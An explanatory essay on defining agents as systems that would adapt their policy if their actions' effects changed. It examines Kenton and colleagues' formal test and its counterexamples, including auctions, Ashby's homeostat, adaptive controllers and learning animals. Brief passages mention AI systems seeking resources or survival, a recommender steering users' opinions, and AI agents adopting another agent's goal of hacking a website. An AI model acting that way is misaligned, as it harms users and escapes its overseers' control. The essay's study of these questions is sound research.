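# Counterexamples to defining agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change

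## What does it mean to define an agent by how it would adapt?

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence research, an agent is roughly a thing that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the standard example, and animals and companies usually count too, but stones do not. People disagree about other cases, such as thermostats, bacteria and chess programs. An economist writing a textbook can avoid this disagreement by naming the agents at the outset and giving each a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone facing an unfamiliar machine has no such list and needs a way to tell whether an agent is present.

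*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. This report calls this definition the adaptation criterion.

The definition is motivated by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. An agent picks an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants. If that expectation produces the action, a different expectation should produce a different action, which can be tested. For example, a firm sets its price to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably set a different price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock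 cuts the flow of water as well as any purpose-made plug, so nobody could tell the two apart by their results. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. They do not count the rock as an agent because its fit is an accident.

### The mouse and the cheese

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position, X, matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse has to choose without seeing where the cheese is. Its utility, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is its probability of getting the cheese.

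A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

For a mouse that sets off to the left, the corresponding sum is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

So it should go right. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the general rule:

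advantage of going right = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The product is positive when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it, and then right is the best move. When one is above 0.5 and the other is below, the product is negative and left is best. If either is exactly 0.5, the two moves are equally good.

| p (mouse lands where it aimed) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best move |
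|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from where it aimed, so it does best by aiming away from the cheese. In the last row, the ice and the cheese both change, and the mouse goes right, just as it did before. An experimenter who made both changes together might conclude that the mouse had not responded to either. Kenton and colleagues therefore vary one thing at a time.

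D, X and U are object-level variables, which each take a value in a single run. For example, the mouse went right, it slipped, and it got nothing. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness of the ice, measured by p; the mechanism for U is the distribution of the cheese, measured by q; and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. Since this mouse sees nothing before it moves, its policy can only be "go right", "go left" or a fixed mixture of the two. A policy is a best response if it yields the highest expected utility given all the other mechanisms.

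The criterion concerns changes in a system's policy, not in its individual moves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar mouse that can see the cheese and runs left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. This mouse's moves vary from run to run, but its policy, "go to the cheese", stays the same, so reacting to what it sees does not count as adapting. To find out whether this mouse adapts, an experimenter would have to change what its moves do, say by icing the floor until it mostly slid the wrong way, and then see whether it learned to run away from the cheese.

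### Changes the mouse can and cannot learn of

Kenton and colleagues imagine an experimenter who puts the first mouse into the grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier runs. Suppose the experimenter places the cheese mostly on the left, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1, and leaves it there. This is a mechanism intervention, a lasting change to a mechanism, which the system can learn about and adjust to. After enough hungry runs, the mouse switches to going left. The experimenter measures the new policy by watching many runs (strictly, infinitely many) after the learning has settled.

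Suppose instead that the mouse has already settled on going right, and the experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single run. The mouse goes right and probably misses it. This isn't evidence against the mouse being an agent, because it had no way of knowing the cheese had moved. The experimenter changed the value of an object-level variable but not the mechanism. Game theorists make the same distinction between interventions made before the players choose their policies and those made after.

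*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of agency on this criterion and makes awareness a condition: agents would adapt "if they were aware that their decisions influenced the world in a different way". Without some such condition even people would fail the test, since nobody adjusts to a change they could not have noticed, but people pass easily if they can be told about the change. It is less clear what would count as informing a machine that has no obvious way to receive the information, and the one-sentence criterion leaves this open.

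Facts about the cheese shape the mouse's policy, even though within a run the choice comes first and the cheese last. This doesn't require influence backward in time, because the mouse has learned from earlier runs what lies where. In a later post on the causal view of agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass were replaced with a kind that needs less water, he would likely water it less. "The consequences drive the behaviour," they write, and this is possible because Mr Jones already knows what water does to grass.

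The mouse also responds to the ice and the cheese for different reasons. It wants the cheese for its own sake, but it adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it eats. If position didn't affect that, changing p would not change the mouse's policy. The formal version of the test relies on this difference, using links between mechanisms that Kenton and colleagues call terminal edges. It also requires assumptions that are missing from the one-sentence version.

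### Why safety researchers wanted a definition

Much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that competently pursue goals nobody intended. Such a system may behave well under the conditions its designers foresaw and badly outside them, and it may seek resources or its own survival because these help with almost any goal. Before 2022, researchers were already using causal diagrams of AI systems to work out what a system had an incentive to control. But the person drawing the diagram had to decide which parts of it were agents, often without much justification, and a mistake could make the conclusions about safety wrong. Kenton and colleagues wanted experiments, or at least thought experiments, that would determine which parts were agents.

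A program that recommends videos might shift its viewers' political opinions as a side effect, or it might steer those opinions because predictable viewers click more. If the program's policy would have been different if people changed their minds in a different way, then on Kenton and colleagues' view it is steering their opinions. This seems to be meaningful progress on a question that is otherwise easy to answer with vague claims about what software "wants".

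The demand for such tests has grown since. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, discusses the common objection that software has no goals of its own, only those of its operator. He accepts this for calculators but thinks it fits AI agents less and less. His example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal, hacking the website Hugging Face, that came from another AI agent rather than any human. In reply to the objection, he asks for definitions precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or their absence. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build on the causal approach to ask when several AI systems together form one agent, with goals that none of them has alone.

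One older approach is Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, we may ascribe such states to a system when doing so is useful for prediction. Doing so doesn't help with a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. Kenton and colleagues describe their criterion as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett. Their criterion depends on what the system would do in an altered world rather than on an observer's success in predicting what it does.

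The other approach is based on compression. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by a mapping from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, by a goal that its behaviour serves. In the most general version of the scheme, shorter descriptions start with a higher probability, and Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. For example, describing the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a long list of numbers with no obvious structure, while describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at Go".

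Kenton and colleagues have two objections to Orseau and colleagues' method. When a system has only a handful of possible behaviours, as the mouse does, every description is already about as short as it can get, so there is nothing left to compress. And a method that looks only at actual behaviour may mistake an accidental fit for a purpose. Their example of the second problem is the blocking rock, which seems a poor choice, since "stays where it is" must be among the shortest device descriptions there are. The objection has more force when a complicated mapping happens to serve some goal well. The two approaches can disagree sharply, as they do about AlphaGo's network. It looks strongly like an agent by Orseau and colleagues' method, but if someone reversed the rules so that the lower score won, the network, with its numbers frozen, would keep playing for the higher score.

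### The process that made the system

The plain thermostat raises the same difficulty. Levine points out that if someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a cold room further. Because it does not adapt to this change, Kenton and colleagues hold that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that designed it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change.

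They reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward. The finished program's policy is frozen, so it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Training in the altered world would have produced a different policy, so the training process meets the definition. They concede that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. Language models may be a partial exception, because they can pick up some things from the text of a prompt without retraining.

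If a system's origins count, somebody has to decide where the system begins and ends before applying the criterion. Suppose a plumber had picked out the rock to fit the pipe. The plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock together with its selection meets the criterion. An identical rock that a flood washed into place does not, because no such process put it there. That may well be the right result, but an engineer who asks about a finished program may get an answer about how it was made.

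### Two ways to be wrong

As a definition, the criterion can fail in two ways. It can include systems that do not seem to be agents (false positives). Possible examples are a market and a heating controller that retunes itself when someone swaps the heater. It can also exclude systems that do seem to be agents (false negatives). For example, someone who has sworn to follow a course of action regardless of the consequences has goals and acts on them, but may continue unchanged after learning that the action no longer achieves what they wanted.

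## What does the formal test check, and what does it assume?

Read literally, the adaptation criterion is easy for non-agents to meet. A sea cliff's shape steers the waves that break at its foot. If a storm rearranges the seabed, the same shape can steer the waves differently, and over the following decades the waves can carve the cliff into a new shape. The cliff changes after its effects on the world change, so it meets the criterion, but nobody thinks it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also give a formal test, which is stricter than the one-sentence version and excludes the cliff.

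### Two conditions

The formal test concerns links between mechanisms. One mechanism has a link to another if changing the first, while holding all the others fixed, changes the second. For example, the slipperiness of the ice and the distribution of the cheese both have links to the mouse's policy. A link from the mechanism for W to the mechanism for V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

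1. The mechanism for V still responds to the mechanism for W after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
2. The mechanism for V no longer responds to the mechanism for W once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

The first condition is meant to pick out things the system cares about for their own sake, not just for what they lead to. The second is meant to pick out things that change because of their effects.

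To stop a variable from affecting anything, the experimenter changes the mechanism of each variable that directly depends on it. If Y is one of these, the experimenter gives Y's mechanism a setting m under which Y ignores its causes:

Pr(Y | causes of Y, m) = Pr(Y | m)

This is a mechanism intervention, so an agent can learn that its actions no longer matter.

For the mouse, the advantage of going right was (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p is the chance that it lands where it aimed and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right. The link from the cheese to the mouse's policy meets the first condition, because getting the cheese has no further effects to cut in this example and the mouse switches sides when q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. To check the second condition, the experimenter can set p to 0.5, so that the mouse ends up on either side half the time wherever it aims. The advantage of going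 right is then zero for every value of q, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when q changes, and the link is a terminal edge.

The link from the ice to the policy fails the first condition. If the experimenter cuts the effects of the mouse's position by setting q to 0.5, the advantage is zero for every value of p.

The cliff fails the second condition. Each year is one run, V is the cliff's shape, and W is the waves at its foot. Past waves have carved the present shape, much as past runs have taught the mouse its policy. If engineers installed a machine that sent the same waves at the cliff whatever its shape, turning up the machine would still change how the cliff wears away. The cliff's shape would change with the waves even if it affected nothing, so the link from the waves to the cliff is not a terminal edge.

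The second condition of the formal definition requires a system's response to stop once its effects have been cut. The paper's informal description of this condition is easy to read backwards, as if a system showed its purpose by continuing to respond. A commenter pointed this out on the forum post in which Kenton and colleagues presented the paper.

### From links to agents

Algorithm 1 finds the links and then checks which are terminal edges. To find the links, it takes each pair of variables, holds all the others at fixed values, and looks for a setting of those values in which changing the first variable changes the second. A link meets the first condition for a terminal edge if there is at least one response, but fails the second if any response remains after the cut.

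Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Every other variable is a chance variable, which follows from its causes. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge goes from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D, so U (getting the cheese) is the utility and D (going left or right) is the decision. The algorithm also groups decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or indirectly, and treats each group as one agent.

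### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 1 guarantees that the two algorithms together produce the correct diagram of decisions, utilities and agents, provided that five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | In plain words | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every agent has a decision that can affect its own utility, and each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents | The test merges two agents or misses one |
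| 2 | After any mechanism change, every agent plays a best response in every situation | The test misses agents that do not adjust |
| 3 | When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one | A pointless change of policy hides an agent |
| 4 | Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges | The test counts things as agents that are not |
| 5 | The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, with the agents aware of it | The test misses agents that never get a reason to adapt |

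The proof that the test finds every decision describes an experiment. Suppose an agent chooses between 0 and 1, and its choice can affect its utility through a chain of other variables. The experimenter makes each variable in the chain copy the one before, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives 0. By Assumption 2, the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, and the agent switches to 0, which meets the first condition. If the experimenter cuts the effects of the choice, all policies are equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent does not switch, which meets the second condition. By Assumption 5, the experimenter can make all these changes.

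The proof that the test finds no false decisions is much shorter. Assumption 4 rules out terminal edges into the mechanism of anything that is not a decision, so the theorem assumes that there are no false positives rather than proving it. If a market or a self-adjusting controller meets both conditions without being an agent, it violates Assumption 4, and the theorem does not apply to it. Such a system would not refute the theorem, but it would still be a counterexample to the definition, because the one-sentence criterion makes no exception for it.

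Before introducing the five assumptions, Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a decision. The diagram must include the agent's utility, or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change the agent's best policy in a way that the agent can respond to. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that under these conditions alone, the algorithm "may generate false positives". In *agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues are similarly cautious, writing that a mechanism that adapts to another "may" belong to a decision, and that conditions which are both necessary and sufficient require ideal game-theoretic players.

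The theorem also assumes that some variables in the system are decisions, and shows that the test can recover them. It does not explain what makes them decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result in this limited way, as a set of assumptions under which one can identify the agents that play best responses.

Assumption 4 is a weak form of a common principle in causality research, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. The cliff breaks this principle because its shape responds to the waves, but it does not break Assumption 4, because the shape receives no terminal edge.

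Software can break the principle in the same way. Some researchers proposed a recommender system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, so if people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The predicted clicks are not a decision, since they would change even if they affected nothing. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the system as a whole would then be adapting to how people's opinions shift, so the design may not be as safe as it seemed.

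### How the test can miss an agent

Most false negatives break Assumption 2 or Assumption 5. Someone who keeps an oath after learning that it no longer serves its purpose breaks Assumption 2, because they are not playing a best response, at least if that purpose is all they care about. A general breaks Assumption 5 if he would call off an attack on hearing that the war was over, but no message can reach him.

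Assumption 3 matters too. Suppose the ice sends the mouse left or right at random, and the mouse still aims for the side where the cheese has lately been. This habit neither helps nor harms the mouse, and a real mouse might well have it. But because the mouse's policy still responds to the cheese after its choice has lost all effect, the link fails the second condition, and the test would classify the mouse as not an agent.

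Kenton and colleagues regard Assumption 1 as the most restrictive of the five, and they give two cases that violate it. In the first, a robot helps a human and both have the same utility. The test correctly identifies their decisions but assigns them all to one agent. In the second, one agent's action affects only another agent's utility, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. For example, a teacher gives prizes for good homework. Handing over a prize gains the teacher nothing, since the homework is already done, but pupils who know the teacher's rule work harder. The test misses the teacher because it detects only benefits that come from the action itself, and the teacher benefits from the policy rather than from any particular prize. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the test to such agents.

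### One change is enough

An agent can pass without responding to every change. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to a bidder in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is £80, a bid of £100 wins and the bidder gains £20. No other bid would gain more. If the best rival bid is £110, a bid of £100 loses, but the bidder could win only by paying more than the painting is worth. Bidding £100 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. An experimenter who changed only the rivals' behaviour would see no adaptation, and might conclude that the bidder was like the rock in the pipe.

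But the experimenter can also change the payment rule. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so a bid of £100 gains nothing even if it wins. Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100, and

expected gain = (100 − b) × b/100

This is highest at b = 50, where it equals £25. A bidder who learns of the new rule should halve their bid. If the experimenter instead gave the painting away by lottery and charged nobody, changing the payment rule on paper would give the bidder no reason to change their bid. So there is a terminal edge from the mechanism for the bidder's gain to the bidder's policy, and the bidder passes the test.

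Algorithm 1 would even find that the bidder responds to rivals, because it tries each change under many settings of the other mechanisms. Under the first-price rule, if no rival ever bid more than £40, the bidder would do best to bid just over £40. The algorithm would miss an agent because of a dominant strategy only if that strategy remained best under every change the experimenter could make. Assumption 5 excludes this, since the experimenter can always reverse the outcomes so that the best choice becomes the worst.

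Real bidders faced this change of rule when groups of websites on an advertising exchange switched from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2020. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) estimates that prices rose by 25% to 70% relative to websites that had not switched, which suggests that many bidders at first kept bidding close to what the advertising space was worth to them. After the three later switches, the increase tended to fade over 30 to 60 days, as it would if bidders were learning to bid less. The evidence is indirect because the data contain daily revenue rather than individual bids, and some estimates are noisy.

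If every bidder had played a best response from the start, prices would have settled at their new level immediately. Kenton and colleagues allow for slow learners by measuring policies only after learning has finished, but an experimenter has to decide when it has finished. Goke and colleagues cite research on another platform, where bids for about half of the advertisements were still too high three months after a similar switch. An experimenter who stops too early could mistake a slow agent for something that doesn't adapt.

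The bidding example also shows that Assumption 2 is stronger than the test usually needs. A bidder who lowers their bid from £100 to £80 when the best response is £50 has still changed their policy, which is enough to meet the first condition.

### Can anyone run the test on a physical system?

The test starts from a list of variables already divided into object-level variables and mechanisms. In the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post, Ryan Carey, who had worked on earlier causal diagrams of agents, objected that physical systems do not come divided this way. Somebody has to decide what counts as a policy, and what inside the system counts as representing its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that either question had an objectively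 right answer. He thought the definition brought some conceptual clarity, but mainly by showing how hard it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on such a division, but replied that repetition can supply one. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. If the reward rule is the same in both rounds, changing it changes the first reward, which changes the policy in the second round. Someone can then leave the first round out of the diagram and draw a direct link from the reward rule to that policy. This requires knowing only the choice and the reward in each round. Everitt said the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much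 as a thermostat reflects the decisions of its designers.

Even with a clear division, the labels depend on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the diagram omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it includes the blueprint but omits the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility. These descriptions are compatible, since someone chose the blueprint in order to get a thermometer, and wanted the thermometer in order to get correct readings. But "decision" is not a property that the test finds in the thermometer itself. The number of agents can also change when the diagram uses a coarser set of variables. Zachary Kenton said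 in the discussion that he expected at least one agent to remain, though he had no results to show it.

The test can also take a lot of work. In the simplest version of Algorithm 1, the experimenter may have to check each ordered pair of variables under every combination of values of the other variables. With twenty variables that each take two values, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 combinations for each, or about 100 million cases. Kenton estimated that the work would grow with the square of the number of variables, which accounts for the growth in pairs but not in combinations. The paper mentions that more efficient methods exist, although they need assumptions of their own.

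Everitt wrote that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", because the main value of the work is in clarifying concepts. When another commenter replied that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments, empirical data and real systems, Everitt conceded that he had put it too strongly. He said it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when nobody can run it in practice.

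This seems a good answer to the complaint about cost, since physicists also reason usefully about experiments that nobody will perform. It is a weaker answer to Carey, who complained that people could disagree about which experiment to run. Everitt's point about repetition helps when a system has obvious rounds, as the slot-machine program does, but not all systems do. Suppose a language model tries something early in a conversation, learns that it failed, and does something else. If each reply is a run, the model has learned from an earlier run and changed its policy. If the whole conversation is a run, the model has only reacted to what it observed, without changing its policy.

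## Do thermostats and other feedback controllers pass the test?

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. People readily describe controllers as having goals, such as keeping a room at 20°C, but few would call a thermostat an agent, so controllers are a good place to look for false positives. An ordinary thermostat changes only its output, while some controllers, which engineers have been building since the 1940s, also change the rule that produces the output.

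### Controllers that keep the same rule

An on/off thermostat might turn a heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C. Like the mouse that can see the cheese, it reacts to what it observes without changing its policy, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent on its own.

Many controllers also add up past errors, and these are harder to judge. Suppose a controller sets a heater's dial to a running total of these errors, counting degrees below the target as positive and degrees above it as negative. The room needs 1 kW to stay at its target of 20°C, and each step on the dial supplies 1 kW, so the dial settles at 1. If half the heating element burns out, each step supplies only 0.5 kW. The room cools and the total grows until the dial reaches 2 and the room is back at 20°C. The controller has compensated for a change in the effects of its actions, although it has no sensor on the heater.

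Even so, the controller follows the same rule as before, setting the dial to the accumulated error. It keeps following this rule if someone rewires the heater to cool. When the room is too cold, the controller turns up the cooling, which makes the room colder, and this continues until the dial reaches its maximum.

Someone could object that the line between output and rule depends on what counts as a run. If each day is a run, and the dial setting at midnight is the policy for the next day, then the burnt-out element changed the policy from "1" to "2", and the controller meets the one-sentence criterion. It still does after the rewiring, when the policy changes for the worse, because the criterion does not require an improvement. But the controller fails the stricter formal test. If someone unplugs the heater, the total keeps growing as long as the room is cold, a problem engineers call windup.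 The dial setting therefore still responds to the temperature when the setting has no effect, which violates the second condition for a terminal edge.

### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that did change its own rule. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that he thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed.

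It consisted of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents a unit received pushed its magnet one way or the other. With some connections the magnets settled in the centre and returned there after a push, while with others they swung further and further out.

Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which set the strength and direction of a connection. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. Together the four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Whenever a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. The machine therefore went through random settings and stayed at the first one that made it stable.

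In one experiment, Ashby fed a single unit's output back into itself. When he pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection, so the current pushed the magnet outwards instead of back. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another experiment, he joined two units and reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch settled in a position that reversed the effect of the second on the first, so the two reversals cancelled out.

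Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot, which keeps the wings level by moving flaps on them. If a mechanic connects the flaps the wrong way round, the automatic pilot's actions have the opposite effect, which is the kind of change the adaptation criterion concerns. An ordinary automatic pilot would then make every roll worse until the plane crashed. One built like the homeostat would make the roll worse only until it was large enough to move the switches.

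The homeostat can be described as never changing its rule, because its switches were part of the machine and always stepped in the same way. Ashby accepted this description but did not think it settled the matter. Someone who could see only the magnets would see one pattern of behaviour give way to another, while someone who could also see the switches would see a single machine following fixed laws throughout. The same is presumably true of a mouse, if its brain learns by fixed laws. So anyone who rejects the homeostat because it follows fixed laws would have to reject the mouse too.

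### A heater of unknown sign

Nothing guaranteed that the homeostat would find a stable setting, or how soon. In the 1980s control theorists found a self-adjusting controller for which they could prove success. Imagine a vat of chemicals whose reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so that any departure from the target temperature tends to grow. Let x be the error in degrees and u the setting of a temperature-control unit. Writing x′ for the rate at which x changes,

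x′ = ax + bu

Here a is the rate at which an error grows if left alone, and b is the effect of the unit. The designer does not know whether turning the unit up heats the vat (b is positive) or cools it (b is negative).

*Switching Functions* (Ilchmann, 1999) explains a simple method that would work if the designer knew that b was positive. The controller opposes the error with a strength k, so that u = −kx, and k rises as long as there is any error. Eventually k is large enough to overcome the vat's own tendency to run away, the error dies out, and k levels off. But if b is negative, the output adds to the error, and raising k makes the error grow faster.

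The engineer Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth controller could manage without knowing the sign of b. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved him wrong the same year, as Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, recount. Willems and Byrnes (1984), in *Global adaptive stabilization*, then gave a controller of this kind for a wide class of linear systems. A simple version is

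u = N(k)x, k′ = x², N(k) = k² cos k

The feedback gain N(k) sets how strongly and in which direction the controller reacts to an error. As before, k can only rise, and it rises faster when the error is large. But now the gain is positive until k reaches about 1.57, negative until about 4.71, then positive again, and so on, and the factor k² makes each swing larger than the last. The controller therefore pushes first one way and then the other, with increasing force, until the error disappears.

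To see why this always works, multiply the first equation by x. The left side becomes the rate of change of x²/2, and since x² = k′, the right side becomes (a + bN(k))k′. Adding up both sides from the start, when the error was x₀ and k was k₀, gives

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + a(k − k₀) + b ∫ N(κ) dκ

where the integral runs from k₀ to k. For this choice of N, starting from k₀ = 0, the integral equals (k² − 2) sin k + 2k cos k. As k grows, this swings between positive and negative values of roughly the size of k², while the term in a grows only in proportion to k. So if k rose without limit, the right side would sooner or later be negative, whether b was positive or negative. The left side is a square and cannot be negative, so k has to stop rising. And since k is the running total of the squared error, it can stop only if the error dies away.

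Suppose a = 1 and the vat starts one degree from the target with k at zero. The formula gives the figures below. In the last column, someone reverses a heating unit after the controller has settled, and a slight disturbance gives the controller an error to react to.

| | Unit heats (b = +1) | Unit cools (b = −1) | Heating unit reversed after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 2.3 degrees | 7.1 degrees | 6.1 degrees |
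| Final value of k | 2.80 | 6.13 | 5.94 |
| Final gain, N(k) | −7.4 | +37 | +33 |

With a heating unit, the controller starts by pushing the wrong way and reverses once. With a cooling unit, it starts by pushing the right way, but the gain must exceed 1 to stop the error from growing, and it never exceeds 0.55 during the first swing. So k keeps rising, the gain turns negative and makes the error grow faster, and the controller succeeds only on the third swing.

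The last column most closely matches the adaptation criterion. When someone reverses the effect of the controller's output, its rule changes from opposing the error with a gain of −7.4 to using a gain of +33, as the reversed unit requires. The one-sentence definition therefore counts a controller made of three short formulas as an agent.

### How well does it adapt?

The proof does not cover how the controller behaves before it settles. Brogliato (1992) calls this behaviour "quite violent" in such controllers, and the example above is consistent with that, since an initial error of one degree grows to seven.

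A steady draught on the vat causes a worse problem, because k then never levels off. For k to level off, the error would have to fade to zero, but with no error the controller's output would also be zero, and the draught would push the vat off target again. The gain therefore keeps changing sign even though the effects of the controller's output have not changed. Berger and colleagues describe a remedy that stops k from rising while the error is within some tolerance, but the designer then has to accept an error of up to that size.

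The proof works from any starting point, so the controller can recover from one reversal, or from several if it has time to settle in between. A unit that keeps changing sign is harder to control. *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems with Less Conservative Controllability Conditions* (2022) points out that many results for this case hold only for a limited time, and uses a special kind of gain function to avoid this limit. These are limits on how well the controller adapts, though, and people also adapt badly when the world keeps changing.

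A system can also recover from a reversal without any change of rule. In *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025) construct a process whose direction of response depends on the size of the input. Inputs of up to about 22 units push it one way, inputs between about 22 and 534 push it the other way, and so on. Their controller follows a fixed formula that pushes harder as the error approaches a limit, and the limit tightens over time. If the first push is in the wrong direction, the error grows and the input increases until it pushes the process the right way, so the formula succeeds with either sign. Berger and colleagues concede that the example may look artificial, but an experimenter who checked only whether the error went away after a reversal would wrongly conclude that the controller had changed its rule.

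### When the output affects nothing

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their formal test to self-adjusting controllers, but the result follows from their definitions. An experimenter would check the second condition for the vat by unplugging the unit, so that b = 0, and seeing whether the rule still responds to anything.

Suppose someone does this, and separate equipment brings the vat back to its target temperature from one degree away. If the error x shrinks at rate r, so that x′ = −rx, then k ends up at 1/(2r).

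- If r = 0.5, k ends at 1 and the gain at +0.54.
- If r = 0.25, k ends at 2 and the gain at −1.66.

The controller's final rule and the direction in which it would push both depend on how fast the other equipment works, although the controller's output does nothing in either case. So the link from the temperature to the rule fails the second condition. Every other link fails too, because the outside world affects the rule only through the error, and the error affects the rule in the same way whether or not the unit is plugged in. Under the formal test, the system therefore contains no decision, and so no agent.

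The homeostat fails for the same reason. The switch keeps stepping through its 25 positions while someone holds the magnet beyond the magnet's limit, and stays still while someone holds the magnet in the centre. The switch's setting responds to the magnet's position even when the unit's current has no effect.

The formal test excludes these two machines, which few people would call agents, because they search by trial and error. That is a problem because many animals do the same. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit at the floor until it happened to press the pedal, and after about ten trials it usually went straight there. If Mowrer had disconnected the pedal, a rat on a live floor would presumably have kept trying one thing after another, while a rat on a dead floor would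 not. Its policy would still have depended on the shocks after its actions had stopped affecting them. Waiting for the rat to give up would not solve the problem, since a rat that has given up behaves differently from one that never had a shock.

Much simpler organisms search in this way too. The biologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of coloured grains at *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that lives attached by its foot. The *Stentor* bent to one side, then briefly reversed the water current carrying the grains towards it, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Each response gave way to the next because the grains kept coming. It would probably have gone through the same series even if nothing it did could have kept them off.

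These cases don't refute the theorem behind the formal test, because a rat that keeps switching when nothing works violates Assumption 3, which rules out pointless changes of policy. But that assumption also excludes a large share of the animals that learn. A learner can satisfy it if it can find out that its actions do nothing and then stop experimenting, or if someone can tell it that they do nothing, but a rat usually has to experiment to find out.

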